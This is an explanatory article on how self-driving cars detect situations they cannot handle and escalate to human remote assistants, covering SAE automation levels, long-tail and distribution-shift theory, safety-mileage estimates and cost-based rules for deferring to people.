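# Why automated systems struggle with unfamiliar situations and need human help: the case of self-driving cars

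## How a self-driving car handles a situation it does not recognise

Automated systems follow rules that people wrote in advance, patterns that software extracted from data, or both. These work well in situations that recur. A situation is novel when neither the rules nor the data cover it well enough for the system to act correctly. The usual safeguard is escalation, in which the system passes the decision to a person.

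Self-driving cars put this safeguard to hard use. They meet odd cases in public, at speed, among people who never agreed to take part in a trial, and a car that waits for an answer is itself an obstacle. Engineers call the hardware and software that does all the driving, while it is on, an automated driving system, or ADS. The term comes from the standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which supplies most of the field's vocabulary. (The standard also lists "self-driving" as a deprecated term, with little effect on ordinary usage.)

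### From sensors to steering

Most descriptions of an ADS divide its work into sensing, planning and acting. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical layout. A perception module uses data from cameras and lidar (laser range-finding) to locate the car on its map and model the objects around it. A prediction module estimates where those objects will be next. The planning stage then chooses a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, finds a collision-free path that carries it out, and sets the speed along that path. A control module converts the planned path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

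Makers depart from this layout in various ways, and some train a single large network to turn sensor data into a path. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that even such an "end-to-end" model must implicitly contain the same capabilities.

Engineers can build most of these modules in two ways. In a rule-based module, a programmer writes the condition and the response, such as "if the signal ahead is dark, stop, then cross in order of arrival". In a learned module, a training program adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until its outputs match a large set of examples, such as images that people have labelled "red light" or "cyclist". No programmer specifies what a cyclist looks like, and it is hard to tell from the trained network how it recognises one.

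Current systems generally combine learned components with hand-written rules. Perception is mostly learned, since hand-written descriptions of a pedestrian in the rain never worked well. Planning varies more between companies, and written traffic rules or hard safety limits often constrain what a learned planner may propose. The mixture is still changing. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes Autoware 2.0, the next version of an open-source driving package from the Japanese company TIER IV, as "hybrid". The two kinds of component also depend on each other. For example, a written rule about unlit traffic lights has no effect until a perception module, probably a learned one, detects that the light is out.

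### One car at one dark signal

Suppose a driverless car comes to a crossroads where the power has failed. Its map shows a traffic signal there, and its cameras detect the signal housing but no lit lamp. The cause could be a power cut, glare, a lorry blocking part of the view, or a flashing light captured between flashes.

Human drivers are supposed to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, as O'Kane (2025) noted in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, built the same rule into its cars. Everyone stops, and whoever arrived first goes first. To follow the rule, the car has to determine the order of arrival and predict whether other drivers will respect it, since some won't. Even with the right rule, the system can still calculate a high level of uncertainty about whether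 the signal is dead or what another driver will do.

At this point, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the car "may occasionally request a confirmation check". A member of staff reviews the request and replies, and the car crosses. This usually happens without trouble, but during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that some replies came late.

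The car in this example had a rule but could not determine with enough certainty that it applied. Other situations are more novel, because no rule fits and nothing in the training data resembles the scene. Both cases look the same from the outside, since the car has stopped and is waiting for someone to help.

### The escalation chain

The episode at the crossroads breaks down into six steps, and each can fail separately.

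1. Notice the problem. Some part of the system has to register that its reading of the scene, or its plan, is doubtful. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence sends no request at all.
2. Reach a safe state. Developers generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure, as Fortune (2025) reported after the blackout. That is easy at a stop line and much harder in the middle of a junction or on a fast road.
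3. Ask. The car sends a request, with enough information for a distant person to understand it.
4. Get an answer. Someone has to be free, has to grasp the scene from what the screen shows, and has to reply over a working connection before the scene changes.
5. Check the answer. The system compares the advice with what its own sensors report.
6. Act. The car makes the move, or stays where it is, or goes to stop somewhere better.

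The order of stopping and getting help is not fixed. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that a car which only receives advice must stop before anyone can help it, whereas a remote driver can take control of a moving vehicle ahead of a known difficulty. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison favours his employer's product. It still seems true that if a car has to stop before it can get help, every request puts a stationary vehicle in the way of surrounding traffic.

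Accounts of step 5 differ on whether staff advise the car or instruct it. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff provide advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". InsideEVs, covering the blackout, described the staff as informing the vehicle what to do, which sounds more like an instruction. German law settles the matter for vehicles in that country. Shi and colleagues explain that a "technical supervisor" may approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or suggest another, but the car must verify it and can refuse if it would put someone at risk.

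Shi and colleagues also note that a person is often most useful when the car is wrong about an obstacle, for example when it mistakes a shadow for something solid. To follow the person's advice, the system has to disregard its own detection, which may weaken the collision avoidance meant to guard against the person's mistakes. The researchers therefore hold that the person must keep watching whenever advice takes the car outside the conditions its system can handle.

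### Where the system is meant to work

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an ADS is meant to function, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One car's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city in any weather except heavy snow. SAE International (2021) states in a chart for the general public that Level 3 and Level 4 features "will not operate unless all required conditions are met".

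A self-driving car can meet an unfamiliar situation without leaving its operational design domain (ODD). An unlit traffic light on a mapped street in clear weather, for example, may be within the ODD, but the system may still be unable to handle it. The car can also encounter conditions outside its ODD that it easily identifies, such as heavy snow.

Novel situations keep turning up inside the ODD because of the long tail, the very large number of kinds of event that are each rare but together common. In an invented example, if there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and a fleet meets each kind once every ten million miles, it meets an odd event every thousand miles on average. Hans and Walter attribute much of the difficulty to temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites and crash scenes, where temporary markings replace the usual ones and a person holding a sign may overrule the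 permanent signs. They argue, without measuring it, that the variety of scenarios there grows "exponentially". They also expect the need for help to shrink as systems learn to handle more of these cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it encounters in use. It can occur even when every object is familiar. For example, nearly every traffic signal in a perception network's training images may be lit, but a blackout turns off nearly every signal in a district within seconds.

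### Who is the fallback

When an ADS fails or leaves its ODD, someone or something must handle what happens next. J3016 calls this the fallback and sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, partly by who performs it. Three of these levels matter for escalation.

| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The human driver, with continuous help on steering and speed | The driver, at every moment | Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro |
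| 3 | The ADS, within its ODD | A "fallback-ready user", after a request or an evident malfunction | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS itself | Waymo's driverless taxis |

Strictly speaking, a Level 2 car has no automated driving system (ADS), because the human is always the driver. The car may sound an alert, but the driver is supposed to catch the problem with or without one.

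At Level 3, the person may stop watching the road but must stay able to resume driving. Under SAE's conditions, given in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, the user must be qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to requests from the system and to obvious failures. The user also decides whether and how to stop the car, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. If the user does nothing, SAE's standard allows for a last resort such as stopping in the lane. Mercedes-Benz won the first American approval for a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2023. However, UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems* reports that Drive Pilot ran only at around 40 mph and on certain roads, and that the company is now turning to Levels 2 and 4 in the United States.

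A Level 4 automated driving system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The SAE standard J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, places Waymo's driverless taxis at this level. A Level 5 system would be able to drive in all the conditions that humans can manage.

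A Level 4 car is its own fallback, so it calls a human only to get the trip moving again. SAE International's revision of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026) includes the phrase "human driving not needed to mitigate risk" in its short description of Level 4. Under this scheme, the car is already safe once it has stopped. That assumption may not hold, because a stopped car can block a fire engine or sit in the path of a lorry.

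### Takeover, remote assistance and remote driving

People can help an ADS in three main ways. In a takeover, a person inside the vehicle resumes driving, either on their own initiative or after the system issues what J3016 calls a "request to intervene". Some writers, including Hans and Walter, also use "takeover" when a remote driver assumes control. But a remote driver sees a delayed camera picture and cannot feel the car's motion, so it is better to keep the word for people on board.

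J3016 defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a human elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip after meeting a situation its ADS cannot manage. The ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, a human elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo states that its service does not rely on remote drivers.

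Remote assistance can be hard to distinguish from remote driving. A remote worker with a steering wheel and pedals looks like a driver, but the car's software might treat a turn of the wheel only as a hint to avoid the object ahead. Shi and colleagues propose classifying the work by where the human's input enters the vehicle's system, regardless of the equipment used. Input to the sensing or planning stage counts as assistance, while input sent straight to the controllers or actuators counts as driving. This test is workable, but an outsider would need access to the software to apply it. They also found that some writers include remote driving in "remote management" and others exclude it. J3016 avoids the term "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.

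It is also unclear whether Waymo's confirmation checks count as remote assistance. The standard refers to a situation that the ADS "cannot manage", but a car with a working rule for dark signals can arguably manage and is only requesting confirmation. Including or excluding these checks changes any count of how often the cars need people.

Brettin and colleagues found a more serious gap. An ADS might reach a construction site outside its ODD and call a remote operator, who guides it in. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car properly and the ADS is somewhere it was not designed to work, so neither can be relied on for a safe stop. They write that J3016 does not directly address remote help outside the ODD. The standards also differ on who brings the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 names a user or the ADS, another standard names only the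 system, and a third names nobody. They add that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people would accept, so the term should not be read as "safe". Both papers used the 2021 edition of J3016, and the revision of September 2026 may have closed some of these gaps.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help to assess how well the escalation chain works. Theory can show why any system of a given design should be expected to fail in certain ways, but not how often it will do so on real roads. Tests of driving software measure failure in rare or unseen scenes, under conditions the testers chose. Experiments with people measure how quickly and how well someone takes over or gives advice, often in a simulator for safety. Company records are the main source on how remote assistance works day to day, but the companies have an interest in how it looks. An incident investigation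 can establish in detail which step failed in one case, but not how often such failures occur. Findings from aviation, medicine and AI agents help to separate problems specific to cars from those that arise wherever a machine hands a decision to a person.

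## Theory: why written rules and learned patterns both run out

The car at the dark crossroads had a rule for dead signals but could not determine whether it applied. Logicians and lawyers described this difficulty decades before driverless taxis existed. Statistics provides the corresponding theory for patterns that software learns from data, including a way to roughly estimate how often a system will encounter something new.

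### The potato in the tailpipe

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, identified the qualification problem in 1977. An action succeeds only if a very large number of conditions hold, and nobody can list them all. In his best-known example, which Ginsberg and Smith repeat in *Reasoning About Action II*, turning the key starts a car only if the tank has fuel, the wiring is intact, and there is no potato in the tailpipe. A program that tried to check every such condition first would never set off.

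Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties. The program may lack the terms to describe some condition. Even with the right terms, there may be too many conditions to write down. And if someone did write them all down, checking them before every action might take too long.

One remedy is for the programmer to write a default rule that an action works unless something disables it, and then list the disablers. The program assumes that none is present until it finds evidence of one, so it doesn't have to check for each of them before acting. But somebody still has to write the list, and the entries interact.

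Ginsberg and Smith show the interaction with toy blocks on a floor. Moving block A to a new spot fails if block B is already there, so the programmer adds a rule that an occupied destination disables the move. But if a bar joins A and B, B moves out of the way as A moves, so the rule needs an exception for joined blocks. If a third block, C, is where B would have to go, neither B nor A can move, so the exception needs its own exception. Each clause has to account for the side effects of the move, which multiply as the world becomes more complicated. Even with separate blocks, a world of n blocks needs on the order of n² disabling facts, because every block can be in the way of every other.

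The paper proposes checking results instead of listing obstacles. The program works out what the world would look like after an action, and rejects the action if the result breaks a general law, such as that two objects cannot occupy the same place. This is far more efficient, but a person must still specify, for each action, which laws can prevent it. For example, an engine cannot run with a potato blocking its exhaust, but that law alone does not determine whether turning the key has no effect or blows the potato out. The paper also leaves out obstacles that the program has no terms to describe, which may be the most troublesome ones in traffic.

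McCarthy described expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, as "brittle". They are hard to extend beyond their intended scope, and they usually cannot detect when a case falls outside it.

### No vehicles in the park

The wording of a rule can also leave cases undecided. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. Human invention and natural processes keep producing such cases. Nobody can settle them by deduction from the rule, because the deduction would need the premise "this is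 a vehicle", which is the point in doubt. Someone has to decide, and a sound decision seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

An ADS's perception module makes such decisions many times a second. It may have to decide, for example, whether a person on roller skates holding on to the back of a van is a "pedestrian", a case well into the word's penumbra.

Lon Fuller answered Hart with an example from the core. As Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but whoever wrote the rule probably did not want to keep out a memorial.

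The truck is harder for an automated system than the roller skates. A doubtful label may produce a low confidence score, which can trigger a request for help. With the truck, nothing triggers a request, because every label is correct and every score may be high.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, has collected similar cases from the road. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes in which a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains signs, poles and people, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is attached to the ground.

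### A solid line and a fallen tree

Rules also conflict. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a self-driving car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The car can pass only by crossing the line. If its rules forbid that, it has to wait, and waiting breaks the rule against obstructing the road.

Engineers can rank the rules or assign a penalty for breaking each one. In an invented example, crossing the line carries a penalty of 100 points and each second of delay adds 1, so the car crosses after 100 seconds. It would also cross the line after 100 seconds in a queue at a railway crossing, which could be fatal. The programmer therefore allows the car to cross only to pass obstacles that are not vehicles. But the car should also pass a broken-down van, so the programmer adds an exception for vehicles with flashing hazard lights. Drivers who join the back of a sudden queue also switch on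 their hazard lights, so the programmer has to add another clause, and then one more for a police officer waving traffic back.

None of these repairs is difficult by itself, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene affect whether the car should cross the line, they combine in 2^20 ways, or just over a million. Thirty facts give more than a billion. Most combinations never occur or don't change the answer, but the programmer has to know which ones.

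### What a learned system assumes

Machine learning avoids much of this work because the developer supplies examples, and many of the exceptions come with them. But the developer has to assume that the training cases and the cases met in use come from the same distribution, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. If that is true and there are enough independent examples, the error rate on test cases held back from training will be close to the error rate in use. If the situations or their proportions change, the test error rate is no longer a reliable estimate of the error rate in use.

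Koopman illustrates the problem with two clusters of driving data, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after the rain lies between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the data provide no basis for any response.

How much worse can a system get when the mix changes? Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues gave a standard answer in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It applies to a classifier h that gives yes-or-no labels and comes from some family of possible classifiers:

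εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S, the source, is the distribution of training cases, and T, the target, is the distribution of cases in use. The error rates of h on S and T are εₛ(h) and εₜ(h). In words, the error in use is at most the error in training, plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ, plus the error that even the best single model for both distributions would make.

The difference term, ½ d, depends on the family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on training cases and at some rate in use, and ½ d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

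To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in use at most ½ d more often than they do in training. In training, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A blackout illustrates what d measures. Imagine one network that finds traffic signals by their housing and another that finds them by the lit lamp. The two almost always agree on training images, where nearly every signal is lit, but they disagree about almost every signal in a blackout. If the family contains both networks, ½ d is at least roughly the share of blackout scenes that contain a signal, so the bound allows a network to miss all of those signals. The developer cannot tell from the test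 score which of the two networks the training produced.

λ is large when the right answer itself changes. If drivers in one city flash their headlights to mean "go ahead" and drivers in another flash them to mean "stay back", no classifier that works from the image alone can be right in both places.

The bound gives only an upper limit on error, and real systems often do much better. It is also hard to use in advance, because a developer can estimate d from unlabelled recordings of both settings only once the new setting has occurred or someone has guessed what it will look like.

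### Cues that stop holding

Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label, even if it has no real connection to the object. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rainy days or construction zones, so it lacked the yellow raincoats and work clothes that people wear to be visible to drivers. The system treated anything yellow as a road sign, which had worked on the training images.

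Cues can also fail because of what is next to or behind an object. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed examples of software missing a person next to a light pole and failing to detect something in front of a dark vehicle. Haze and a slightly unfocused camera also caused significant problems.

Adding yellow raincoats to the training set may fix the network's errors with raincoats, but it does not reveal which other cues the network depends on. Retraining may not even correct the error it was meant to fix. Koopman suspects that this is a particular weakness of end-to-end models.

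### The arithmetic of rare events

Rare events cause trouble even when the distribution stays the same. If a kind of event makes up 0.01% of cases, a network that fails on all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Koopman compares this to a lottery. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the records of a million tickets will almost certainly not include one, and anyone estimating the payouts from those records would leave out the largest.

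The recorded data can still be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of an unseen type. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N₁ types occur exactly once among N recorded events, the Good-Turing estimate of that chance is N₁/N.

To see why, suppose one of the N events, chosen at random, came last. Its type would have been new if no other event shared it, which is true of exactly N₁ of the N events.

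In an invented example, a fleet has recorded 1,000,000 unusual events, and 2,000 types of event appear only once among them. The chance that the next unusual event is of a type not yet recorded is about 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. If the fleet records 10,000 unusual events a day, about 20 of them will be of types it has never recorded before.

The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A blackout breaks this assumption, because hundreds of cars meet the same rare event in one evening. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of event. If an overturned lorry and an overturned lorry carrying live bees are separate types, N₁ goes up.

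The unseen share falls more slowly when new types appear more quickly. If the number of types seen after n events grows as n^a, where a is between 0 and 1, the chance that the next event is a new type is the slope of that curve, which is proportional to n^(a−1). The fleet then needs 2^(1/(1−a)) times as much data to halve that chance.

| Value of a | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
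| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | 32 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

A value of 0.8 arises if the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(−1.25). This is a version of Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often different words occur in a language. Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* uses the same exponent of 1.25 and derives a scaling exponent of 0.1, which the company considers close to what people observe in practice. If error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

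That is slower than the fall in the unseen share, and Mobileye attributes the difference to noise. A human driver and an automated one may take different paths through a complex junction and both be right, so a few examples of a rare scene carry little information about how to drive in it. Mobileye's *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* also conjectures that deep networks scale even worse than its simplified model. Mobileye sells driving systems, so it has an interest in which training methods look promising. The derivation also assumes a distribution, and the true value of *a* for public roads is unknown.

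### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman used round numbers to show why the shape of the tail matters. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its developer tests it for a billion miles, which produces about 1,000 surprises, and fixes every problem that turns up.

Suppose a self-driving car meets a surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles, and the developer sees only about 1% of them. After those are fixed, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

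Before the repairs, the two cars have the same safety record, but the Good-Turing estimate distinguishes them by how many kinds of surprise appear exactly once in the test. For the car with 100 kinds, almost none do. About 99% of the surprises recorded for the car with 100,000 kinds are the only one of their kind, so about 99% of its future surprises will be of kinds the test didn't record.

The post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces Koopman's position paper on the subject, concludes that a heavy tail could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. A vehicle would also need a way to detect when it was facing a surprise.

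Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the evidence for one is still indirect. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) analysed large trajectory datasets from human-driven and automated vehicles. A power law with one or two parameters fitted both, with nearly identical tails and an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. It did much better than models based on the bell curve. But the data describe how vehicles behave, including rare and dangerous deviations, while Koopman's argument depends on how many kinds of situation a car may meet, which the data do not count.

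### How many miles would prove a car safe

A developer could try to avoid the question of types by driving a great many miles and counting the crashes. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how many miles this would take. Its benchmark is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

They began with the most favourable case, a car that never has a fatal crash during the test. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, the chance of n such miles in a row is R^n. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the tester needs

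n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With R at 99.9999989% and C at 95%, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so for injuries the same formula gives only about 4 million miles.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. A safer car would take even longer to measure, because deaths would be less frequent.

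A fleet of 100 was nearly twice the 55 test cars Google had in 2016, but it looks small now. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant redid the calculation with 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, and found that they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

A larger fleet does not solve other problems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same discussion, Koopman (2025) pointed out that each software update or change in the roads may invalidate earlier driving experience. If updates come weekly, as he suggested they may, 14 years of driving would cover hundreds of different versions. The human benchmark also varies a great deal with conditions, and companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look good. A good average can hide a danger concentrated in one group of road users.

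### Transfer, simulation and human drivers

In his calculation, Koopman counts every new type of surprise as unsafe, but a system may handle an unseen type safely. The rate of failures from novelty is the share of unusual events that are of an unseen type, multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles such an event. If 0.2% of unusual events are of an unseen type and the system mishandles 5% of those, one unusual event in 10,000 goes wrong because it is new.

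General-purpose models are the best reason to expect that chance to fall. Developers train them on large collections of text, images and video, which may include thousands of fallen trees even if the driving logs contain none. In the terms of the Ben-David bound, broader training data may bring S closer to T. This could help even with local customs, which Koopman counts among the things a car needs to know. One of his examples is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. People have written about that custom online, so a model may have learned something about it before processing any video of Pittsburgh.

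Koopman doubts that this goes far enough. He thinks machine learning has no common sense and is "uneven at best" at imitating it. Tests of reasoning models on unusual driving scenes are better evidence than either side's intuition. But a system can have information about a custom without being able to recognise, within a second or two, that the driver opposite is about to follow it.

Simulation addresses the shortage of rare examples. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing dangerous happens, so nearly all random tests simulate safe cases. With a method called importance sampling, a tester can make the car in front brake hard much more often than real drivers do, and then correct for the change. If hard braking is 1,000 times too frequent in the simulator, each crash that results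 counts as one thousandth of a crash.

The correction works only if the tester knows how often the event happens in reality, and nobody knows this for very rare types. Koopman also objected in his 2018 slides that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. Generative AI may weaken that objection by producing combinations that no engineer listed. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) claims that the company's tools use generative AI to identify and resolve rare failures systematically. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be sufficient. Few published measurements support either position.

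An ADS also need not be perfect, since human drivers get some unfamiliar situations wrong. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles already includes deaths from those mistakes. Koopman accepts that people have edge cases too, but thinks they usually cope, partly because they sense that something is wrong and slow down before they know what it is. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed because the scene seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see and would have hit if he had driven between them.

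Someone has to measure how often a given system mishandles a type of scene that was absent from its training data, and how often people would mishandle the same scene. The equations and a single anecdote are not enough to establish either rate. For a general-purpose model, even choosing the test scenes is difficult, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data to check what was absent.

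## Theory: how a machine decides to ask for help, and why it can fail to

A system that would mishandle an unfamiliar scene can avoid the mistake by asking a person for help. But asking takes up that person's time and may hold up traffic. Engineers therefore weigh these drawbacks against the risk of a mistake, and they worked out the basic rule for doing so long before driverless cars.

### The price of a question

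Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters. When a letter is smudged, such a machine can give its best guess or reject the letter. Chow assigned a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. He returned to the subject in 1970 with a cost-based model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls pioneering.

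The resulting rule is short. Let p be the chance that the system's best answer is wrong, E the cost of an error and c the cost of a question. Going ahead costs p × E on average, and asking costs c, so the system should ask when

p > c / E

If the penalty is 1,000 for an error and 1 for asking a question, the car should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. At 0.05%, going ahead has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is lower than the penalty for asking. At 2%, going ahead has an expected penalty of 20.

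Researchers usually set the cost of an error to 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form. If asking for help costs c, the system asks when the probability of its most likely label is at most 1 − c. For the car, this threshold is 99.9%. The system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with c = 0.2. The decision is the same at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8.

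### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true value of p, but a real system has only an estimate. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a system makes 10,000 decisions at 99% confidence, about 100 will be wrong.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1,000 and asking for help counts as a loss of 1. A car that puts its chance of error at 0.01% when it is really 5% calculates an expected loss of 0.1 from going ahead, so it doesn't ask. The true expected loss is 50. The rule worked as designed, but the car's estimate was wrong. Overestimating the chance of error does less harm. A car that puts it at 5% when it is really 0.01% asks for help, and takes a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

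*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a network is overconfident about unlit signals but not about red ones, the developer can require more confidence before the car treats a signal as unlit.

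Developers can also correct the confidence estimates. A classifier produces a score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels whose scores differ by 7, the higher one gets 99.9%. In temperature scaling, the developer divides all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out cases. Dividing by 2 lowers the 99.9% to 97.1%.

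Checking calibration at such low error rates takes a lot of data. A developer needs about 3,000 decisions without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for crash-free miles. Like any test result, that limit on the error rate may not hold in a blackout.

### When the person is slow or wrong

Chow's rule charges a fixed price for a question and ignores what happens next. In practice the person answers after t seconds and is wrong with some chance q. If each second of waiting costs w, and a person's error costs as much as the machine's, the car should ask when

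p > q + (c + w × t) / E

In an invented example, the person is wrong 2% of the time and replies after 30 seconds. If the car is waiting on a quiet street, where the penalty for delay is 0.3 per second, the threshold is 2% + (1 + 9)/1,000, or 3%. The threshold rises to 11.1% if the car is blocking a busy junction, where the penalty is 3 per second.

A 10% chance of error does not justify driving on. The car should have asked for help before it entered the junction, or moved to the kerb first, because both choices are bad once it is in the middle. The value of t also depends on how many other cars are asking for help at the same moment.

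The right value for q is the person's error rate on the scenes the car sends. This may be much higher than their average error rate, because a scene that confuses the software can also confuse someone looking at the same camera image.

### Learning to defer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for building the person's strengths and weaknesses into the machine's training. If errors by the machine and the person are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. If the handover instead carries a fixed penalty whatever the person answers, the problem reduces to Chow's.

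Their network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". The training data contain the correct label for each case and the person's own answer. Training always rewards a higher output for the correct label, and it also rewards a higher "defer" output when the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's output settles at the probability that the label is correct divided by 1 + h, where h is the chance that the person is right. "Defer" settles at h divided by 1 + h. If the most likely label has a 70% chance of being correct and the person has a 90% chance of being right, the outputs are 0.37 for that label and 0.47 for "defer", so the network defers.

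A simpler method trains a classifier alone, estimates the person's reliability separately, and compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where this fails. The data contain two groups, the person handles the larger one perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups anyway and probably does badly on each. If training takes the person's ability into account, the model can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, their method was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the simpler one.

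They also tested it on small photographs, with a simulated person who made mistakes at the rates of real annotators.

| | Person alone | Separate confidence scores | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 95.22% | 95.09% | 96.29% |
| Share of images the machine labelled itself | None | 79.48% | 51.67% |
| Machine's accuracy on those images | | 96.09% | 99.2% |

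The gain came with many more questions, as learning to defer sent the person 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the simpler method. The test did not penalize questions. On these figures, the simpler method would score better if the penalty for a question were more than about 4% of the penalty for an error, although a developer could add the question penalty and retrain.

Handing over cases can also concentrate errors in one group. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the simpler method combined them.

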